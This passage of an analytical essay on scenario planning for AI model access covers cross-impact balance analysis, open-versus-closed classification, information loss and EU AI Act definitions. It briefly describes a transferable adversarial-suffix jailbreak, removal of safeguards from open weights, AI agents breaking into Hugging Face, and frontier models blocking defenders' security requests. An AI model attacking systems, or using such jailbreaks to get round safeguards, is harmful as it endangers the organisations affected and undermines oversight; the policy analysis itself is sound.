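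Judging pairs also cannot rule out a combination of three states when each pair within it is possible. Suppose the team rejects its assumption about publication and allows short-lag weights with autonomous AI. It might still consider it impossible for hospitals to contain attacks in such a world. But short-lag weights can occur with contained attacks if AI is only assisted, and autonomous AI can occur with contained attacks if access is restricted. Excluding any of the three pairs would therefore also remove combinations that should stay, so the team has to exclude the combination of all three by hand.

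### Adding up influences with cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed at the University of Stuttgart in 2001, can handle such cases because it adds up the influences on each variable. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains that experts judge how strongly each state of one variable promotes or restricts each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. They judge the effect of access on security separately from the effect of security on access.

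A combination is consistent if, for every variable, no other state gets a higher total than the one in the combination. Write *C*ᵢⱼ(*k*, *l*) for the influence of state *k* of variable *i* on state *l* of variable *j*, and *z*ᵢ for the state of variable *i* in the combination. The rule is

Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *l*) for every variable *j* and every state *l* of it.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Only two are consistent. In one, all five are indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree while the other three disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. The method finds such indirect effects without anyone having to judge them.

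In the agency's example, the three middle access states have identical rows in the morphological table, so we can merge them into one called "intermediate". That leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. All the numbers below are invented.

| Influence of | On access: reserved | On access: intermediate | On access: short-lag weights | On security: contained | On security: uncontained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
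| Capability: assisted | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Capability: autonomous | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Security: contained | −1 | 0 | +1 | | |
| Security: uncontained | +1 | 0 | −1 | | |
| Access: reserved | | | | +1 | −1 |
| Access: intermediate | | | | 0 | 0 |
| Access: short-lag weights | | | | −1 | +1 |

"Reserved" is state 1. The team assumes that neither access nor security influences capability, so the two capability states always tie at a total of 0, which satisfies the rule.

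The combination of short-lag weights, assisted AI and contained attacks is consistent, but only just, because the two security states tie at 0. The totals for access are −2 − 1 = −3 for reserved, 1 + 0 = 1 for intermediate and 1 + 1 = 2 for short-lag weights, so short-lag weights have the highest total, as the rule requires.

Of the twelve combinations, the only other one to survive is reserved access with autonomous AI and uncontained attacks. This result depends heavily on the assumption that serious attacks lead governments and developers to restrict access, while quiet periods encourage them to publish. If the team sets the influence of security on access to zero, six combinations survive instead of two.

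The agency has most reason to fear a world that combines short-lag weights, autonomous AI and uncontained attacks. The team's assumptions rule out this combination for two separate reasons. The team assumes that developers withhold the weights of autonomous models, and that attacks lead to restrictions. Either assumption alone makes the combination inconsistent, so the team would have to drop both to keep it.

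The rule also doesn't account for how long a reaction takes. Suppose developers publish the weights of an autonomous model in June 2030, attacks spread over the summer, and every developer stops publishing in September. On 31 December the June weights could still be less than a year behind the frontier. The world would then be in state 5 on the date the scenarios describe, although the combination is inconsistent under the method. Weimer-Jehle describes a procedure that starts from an inconsistent combination and moves each variable towards its highest-scoring state. In one version, a variable can only move to a neighbouring state, so the states must be ordered. Access in this example would move from short-lag weights to intermediate and then to reserved. But the steps have no set duration, so the team has to supply the timing.

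Dropping combinations is also a concern in risk assessment. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* argues that versions of the method without probabilities are a problem where risk estimates should err on the high side. An inconsistent combination may only be unlikely, and an unlikely disaster can still justify spending on prevention. The agency should keep this combination as a stress test whatever the totals are.

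Adding the judgements also assumes that their sizes are meaningful, not just their order. Weimer-Jehle allows any kind of judgement for which addition and comparison are meaningful, and numbers that express only "weak" and "strong" do not obviously qualify. In the example, if the experts double the effect of access on security, from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2, no combination is consistent. With assisted AI, the procedure then repeats a cycle in which developers publish weights, attacks spread, developers restrict access, attacks subside, and developers publish again. That cycle might be realistic, but a team should not adopt it just because an expert chose 2 instead of 1.

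Teams can therefore vary the numbers and see which results hold. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) also adds shocks to the totals, to test whether consistent scenarios stay consistent when the world deviates from the experts' judgements. The calculations are easy to automate with ScenarioWizard, a program maintained by ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* in Stuttgart.

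Morphological analysis suits a team that wants to rule out plain contradictions and keep an open mind about the rest, while CIB suits a team that can defend its views about causes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes cross-impact analysis, the family of methods that includes CIB, as very complex and suggests that AI companies could use it for particularly important decisions.

### What extra states cost

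Each additional state multiplies the number of combinations and adds to the judgements analysts must make. Cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis needs up to twice as many judgements as morphological analysis because analysts judge the influence between each pair of states in both directions.

| Variables | Combinations | Pairwise judgements | Judgements in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with two states each | 2⁵ = 32 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 80 |
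| One with five states, four with two | 5 × 2⁴ = 80 | 4 × 10 + 6 × 4 = 64 | 128 |
| Six with five states each | 5⁶ = 15,625 | 15 × 25 = 375 | 750 |

Giving only the access variable five states takes fairly little extra time. If experts need three minutes per judgement, it lengthens the morphological analysis from two hours to a little over three. With six five-state variables, the analysis takes nearly 19 hours, and CIB takes more than 37. The British team kept its workload at the low end of this table by using morphological analysis on two-ended axes before scoring its finished scenarios from 1 to 5.

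Teams can skip pairs of variables with no direct connection. The small CIB example needed only 22 of its 32 possible judgements, because no other variable influenced capability. Simulated experts might also reduce the work, but if one AI model plays the whole panel, the members may share blind spots. Real experts also help clarify definitions. Ritchey values the process partly because disagreements over a pair reveal that people understand a term differently or that a state is too vague.

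He also says that two neighbouring states can be merged if they get the same judgement against every other state in the table, and that experts should split a state if they cannot judge it because the answer depends on which part they have in mind. By the first rule, the agency's states 2, 3 and 4 should be one state, at least until the team adds a variable that separates them.

But the test only checks consistency, and the states may still lead to different decisions. If only approved users have near-frontier models, suppliers of hospital software could be among them and find flaws before attackers do. If the public can use the models, attackers can too, though the provider can monitor them and close their accounts. If weights appear after a long lag, the agency has more than a year's warning of what attackers will be able to run unsupervised. A sensible compromise is to check consistency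 with three states, then split the intermediate one again when writing the scenarios that pass.

Splitting state 5 at a lag of six months would be a poor use of the experts' time. In December 2026, the general index and the cybersecurity results would place the world on opposite sides of the boundary. The 48-hour rule would be equally useful on both sides, because attackers would have the weights long before hospitals could replace their equipment.

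### One variable or two

The agency's five states combine who can use near-frontier models with how recent the best published weights are. States 1 to 3 differ only in who can use the models, while states 4 and 5 depend only on the weights. If the best open weights in Take-Off are 18 months behind, that scenario is in state 4, the same as Transformation Economy. But a hospital can buy the best model only in Transformation Economy.

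Using two variables with three states each avoids this problem. One records the audience for near-frontier models (developers and governments, approved users, or the public). The other records published weights (none within 24 months, a long lag, or a short lag). Together they make nine combinations, six of which the single series merges into two states. Transformation Economy becomes "public, long lag" and Take-Off becomes "developers and governments, long lag". The coders also disagree less about Take-Off, because they can agree on the audience even if nobody knows the age of the weights.

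The extra work is modest. Alongside four two-state variables, the two access variables produce 144 combinations instead of 80 and need 81 pairwise judgements instead of 64. However, the team has to watch for a logical connection between the two. If published weights are less than four months behind, the public can by definition use a near-frontier model, at least if they have enough hardware or use a hosting company. A short lag of up to 12 months does not guarantee that, so the combination "developers and governments, short lag" remains possible.

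A single series is enough when the decision depends on only one of the two attributes, or when they move together in every scenario the team considers plausible. If the agency only wanted to know what attackers could run without supervision, it could drop the audience and keep the lag of published weights. But it also needs to know whether hospitals and their suppliers can use the strongest models for defence, so it should use two variables.

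## What is lost when access is reduced to open or closed

Many teams prefer fewer access states because experts then have fewer pairs to judge and most readers already speak of AI as "open" or "closed". People usually call a model open if anyone can download its weights, and closed otherwise. This distinction is enough for some decisions, and a team can check in advance whether it is enough for its own.

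### The case for two values

Publishing a model's weights changes three things at once, according to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (2024): people can customise the model freely, the developer can no longer monitor or control it, and people can run it on computers they choose.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* sets out three options for the government: restricting, monitoring, or promoting the release of models with public weights. NTIA recommended monitoring for now and keeping the option to restrict some models later. It based this on marginal risk, which is the risk that public weights add beyond that from similar models with closed weights, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights that are already public. The comparison with closed models needs exactly two groups, open and closed, and a gradient of access would only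 complicate it.

Kapoor and Bommasani recognize that release has more dimensions, including which components a developer shares, who may use them, for what purposes, and how these change over time. They still divide models into open and closed, which they call "a reductive, but useful, dichotomy", because many of the risks people attribute to open models arise when developers give up exclusive control of the weights. They add the wider availability of open models to the consequences that NTIA named. No other step on the gradient changes as much as releasing the weights. For example, a customer who moves from a website to an API can automate requests, but the developer keeps all its controls.

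People who publish weights draw the line in the same place. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count the release of weights alone as an "open release". They work at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and at Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They started from a general framework for managing AI risks and looked for the parts that stop working once the weights are public. For models of intermediate risk, that general framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy the model, none of which works after the weights are released. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability that is tolerable behind an API can be intolerable in an open-weight model. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because Z.ai's business includes publishing such models. It also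 supports using a two-value variable for access, because a scenario variable is useful if its state changes what the other variables lead to.

Laws and contracts are another reason to treat access as either open or closed, because they need conditions that somebody either meets or doesn't. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law, provided that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Officials could check whether a laboratory had published the weights much more easily than whether it had been "fairly open".

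The line between open and closed is less sharp in practice than in these arguments. NTIA notes that very large models usually run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests are more effective. Kapoor and Bommasani add that companies hosting open-weight models know which ones they are running and could help a developer with monitoring. Customers can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service. But developers still cannot recall copies of open weights, which remains the strongest reason for drawing the line.

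### The case against two values

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) call the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. They expect some models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and look for other ways to get the benefits people want from openness. They recommend staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight of how companies develop and govern AI. They also want developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on when each model component should be released, based on what people can do with different combinations.

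*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Most models could remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as medical archives such as the UK Biobank control who gets their data. Others could experiment with the model in a protected sandbox environment without holding its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without them.

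Nearly everything on these two lists counts as closed. A two-value variable could not represent a government's choice between complete secrecy, access for auditors and a sandbox, because all three would have the same value.

Even so, the critics still draw a line at public weights when they explain the danger. Seger and colleagues define an open-source model, for their own analysis, as one whose architecture and weights are public. They note that anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of code. They also describe an attack, developed on two open models, in which adding a string of odd characters to the end of a request made the model comply. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Publishing one model can therefore make closed models less safe, and a scenario team should consider this before treating open and closed models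 as separate problems.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier work into approaches that treat openness as a gradient, a score or a binary. Some of its classifications suggest that these approaches are not far apart. It lists Kapoor and Bommasani's paper under gradients, although that paper uses a dichotomy, and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework under binaries, although that framework has three classes.

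Tse and colleagues define the problem by whether a model's weights are released, but they then sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish green models in full and must hold back red ones. For yellow models, they can choose among staged release, access for vetted researchers, and an API while they decide about the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in this way. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access and an API opened, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A record that listed access only as open or closed would show a single change, when the weights were published.

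The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the variable is for. Classifying access as open or closed works well for describing a particular danger, but poorly for identifying the precautions available before anyone publishes the weights.

### Measuring the lost detail in bits

Information theory can measure how much detail the two values leave out. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a variable's states have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average information it carries, called its entropy, is

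*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Take the six levels from fully closed to fully open and suppose that a model is equally likely to be at any of them. The entropy is then log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. If a team records the first four levels as closed and the last two as open, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3:

*H* = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits

Reducing access to open or closed loses 1.667 bits, or 64% of the original detail. Someone who knows only that a model is closed needs two more yes-or-no questions to find out which of the four closed levels it is at, while someone who knows only that it is open needs one. The average number of questions is (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 1) = 1.667, which matches the loss in bits.

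How much information is lost depends on how models are distributed over the levels, and real models are not distributed evenly. If half of all models were available through an API, half had downloadable weights and none were at any other level, the six-level scale and the open-or-closed label would each carry exactly 1 bit, so the reduction would lose no information.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether anyone needs the detail. If the team numbered the levels from 1 to 6 and recorded only whether the number was odd or even, the record would preserve a full bit, more than "open or closed" does, but would be useless to policymakers.

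A better measure is how much the variable reveals about a particular question. One such question is whether the developer can still withdraw the model. It can at the first four levels and can't at the last two, so the answer carries 0.918 bits, and knowing whether the model is open or closed supplies all of them. Another question is whether anyone outside the developer's organisation can use the model at all. Only fully closed models are unavailable to outsiders, so the probabilities are 1/6 and 5/6 and the answer carries 0.650 bits. Outsiders can use any open model, but there is a one-in-four chance that they can't use a closed one, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Because two-thirds of models are closed, the average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 × 0.811 = 0.541 bits. Knowing whether a model is open or closed therefore supplies only 0.109 of the 0.650 bits, or about 17%.

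### What statisticians have found

Statisticians mostly advise against dichotomising, which means cutting a measured quantity into two groups. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (2002), drew 50 cases from a simulated population in which two variables had a correlation of 0.40. The correlation in the sample was 0.30 and statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). When they split one variable at its median into a high and a low group, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.15). When they split the other variable too, it fell to 0.06.

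Splitting a normally distributed variable at its mean reduces its correlation with another variable by about a fifth. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* adds that the reduction is larger the further the cut is from the mean.

Splitting variables can also produce effects that aren't there. In a second simulation, with 100 cases, one variable predicted an outcome well, and another, which had a correlation of 0.50 with the first, added nothing to the prediction. After MacCallum and colleagues split both at the median, the second variable appeared to have a significant effect of its own, because it now supplied some of the information the split had removed from the first.

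Suppose the number of cyberattacks depends only on exactly who can use the models, and developers tend to restrict stronger models more tightly. A scenario team that records access only as "open" or "closed" may then mistake the effects of finer differences in access for effects of capability.

Not all of this carries over to access, because MacCallum and colleagues studied quantities with meaningful distances between values, while access levels have an order at most. They object that a median split separates two people with nearly the same score and treats people with very different scores as equal. A defender of the open/closed split can answer that fine-tuning access and downloadable weights are adjacent on the gradient but differ greatly in how much control the developer has.

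According to *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002), dichotomising is justified when the variable is highly skewed or its relation with another variable is non-linear. The developer's power to withdraw a model fits the second exception, because it stays intact up to fine-tuning access and disappears once people have the weights. However, *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out that nobody can detect a non-linear relation with only two groups, so the team has to know where the sharp change occurs before it divides the access levels into two groups. It knows this for withdrawal because a developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded. But the risk of misuse might rise most sharply when the public first gets to query a model, and a team that had already grouped all closed models together would not find out.

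### A test for merging two states

A scenario team can merge two access states if they pass both parts of this test:

- They combine with the other drivers in the same way, so that any world that is possible with one state is also possible with the other.
- They lead to the same decision in each of those worlds.

Ritchey's rule for merging states covers only their compatibility with the other drivers. The cybersecurity agency's three middle states could be merged under that rule but required different plans, so the test also covers the decision.

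The team should merge two neighbouring levels only if they give exactly the same results, because small differences add up from one level to the next. If it merged every level with a neighbour that was almost the same, it could end up with fully closed and fully open models in a single state. It also has to repeat the test whenever it uses the scenarios for a new decision.

Reducing access to open or closed involves at least four mergers, and each is harmless for some policy questions.

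#### Internal-only models and public APIs

A health ministry must decide whether to set aside money for the best diagnostic model for its hospitals. It can budget for a model available through a public API, but if only the developer can use the model, there is nothing to buy and the ministry should spend its effort on negotiating access. Transformation Economy and Take-Off, in the British scenarios, differ in much the same way. The two levels of access also combine differently with other drivers, since businesses can't widely adopt a frontier model that its developer never releases.

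Merging the two levels of access doesn't affect whether an emergency plan can rely on ordering the developer to switch off a dangerous model. The plan can rely on this in both cases, because the developer still holds the weights.

#### Approved users and the public

In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team asked frontier models to help analyse the attack. The Manhattan Institute reports that the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. A government planning its response to cyberattacks therefore needs to know what kind of access its responders have to hosted frontier models. The plan can rely on a version with fewer safeguards if the responders are approved to use it, but if they have only public access, they need an open-weight model in reserve.

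The government may also want to know whether investigators can ask the provider for records of how somebody used a model. They can, whether the user was an approved partner or a member of the public, as long as the user's requests went through the provider's servers and the provider kept the records.

That condition fails if approved users receive the weights themselves. Kapoor and Bommasani define open models as those whose weights are widely available, so the verified downloads that Özcan and colleagues suggest would count as closed, even though the developer could no longer see what each researcher did. Such a release may also not stay closed for long. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, and Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked to the public a week later.

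#### Querying and fine-tuning

A regulator may want to know whether one safety test before launch is enough. If customers can only query the model, they all use the model the regulator tested, at least until the provider changes it. If they can fine-tune it, each customer may create a version with weaker safeguards, so the regulator would need further rules, such as requiring providers to inspect customers' training data.

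A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company can't use a model on those records through querying or fine-tuning access, because both involve sending data to the provider. It needs weights that it can run itself.

#### Open weights and fully open models

An equality regulator is considering whether to ask for legal power to demand training data. Kapoor and Bommasani explain that researchers have to compare a model with its training data to find out whether it has amplified the data's biases. The regulator can download the data if the leading models are fully open, but it needs the new power if developers publish only the weights.

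Attackers need only a model's weights to remove its safeguards, so a bank preparing for attackers who have done this can ignore whether the training data and code were also published. Özcan and colleagues warn that publishing all three gives attackers more to exploit, though they don't measure how much more. A team concerned that hostile groups might rebuild or improve a dangerous model should still distinguish releasing only the weights from releasing the training data and code as well.

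### Where European law draws the line

So far the line between open and closed has been at the weights, but lawmakers can draw it elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but exempts some open-source providers from some of them. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions* cites Articles 53(2) and 54(6) as the relevant provisions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, by the law firm Freshfields, points out that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

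According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence is free and open-source, its provider does not monetise it, and its parameters, architecture and usage information are public. Models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, cannot qualify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers of these models have additional duties even if the models are open-source, such as notifying the Commission during development.

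The table applies both definitions to five invented releases. Except in the last row, the parameters, architecture and usage information are all public.

| Release | Weights-only definition | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Free and open-source licence, no monetisation, no systemic risk | Open | Available |
| The same, but the licence bans commercial use | Open | Not available |
| The same as the first, but the provider monetises the model | Open | Not available |
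| The same as the first, but the model has systemic risk | Open | Not available |
| Public API only | Closed | Not available |

The definitions disagree on three of the five. The European line divides models with downloadable weights by their licence, how the provider makes money and how capable they are, so it does not fall between two levels of the gradient. It also does not match the fully open level, since the published conditions for the exemption do not include releasing the training data.

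Each way of dividing open from closed suits its purpose. The exemption decides which providers get lighter duties, so it reasonably depends on whether they share a model freely and whether the model is dangerous. The weights-only definition identifies when a developer has lost control of a model, and charging money or banning commercial use does not restore that control.

The definition of "open" can change which country appears to lead. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among open-weight releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models have a standard open-source licence (Apache 2.0 or MIT), compared with 29% of American ones. If each country had released 100 such models, the two countries would be tied under the weights-only definition, but China would lead by 81 to 29 under a definition that required one of those licences.

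The exclusion of models with systemic risk is a more basic problem for scenarios about near-frontier AI. Basdevant and colleagues give the Act's threshold for systemic risk as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which a near-frontier model will probably exceed. A team that defined "open" by the European conditions could therefore find that almost no near-frontier model was ever open, however many people had downloaded the weights. The team would see no difference between a world where every leading developer published its weights and one where none did.

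*State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* warns that results can change depending on where a variable is divided into categories. A team that keeps two values can at least write out its full inclusion rule, classify the same scenarios under both definitions, and check whether its decision changes.
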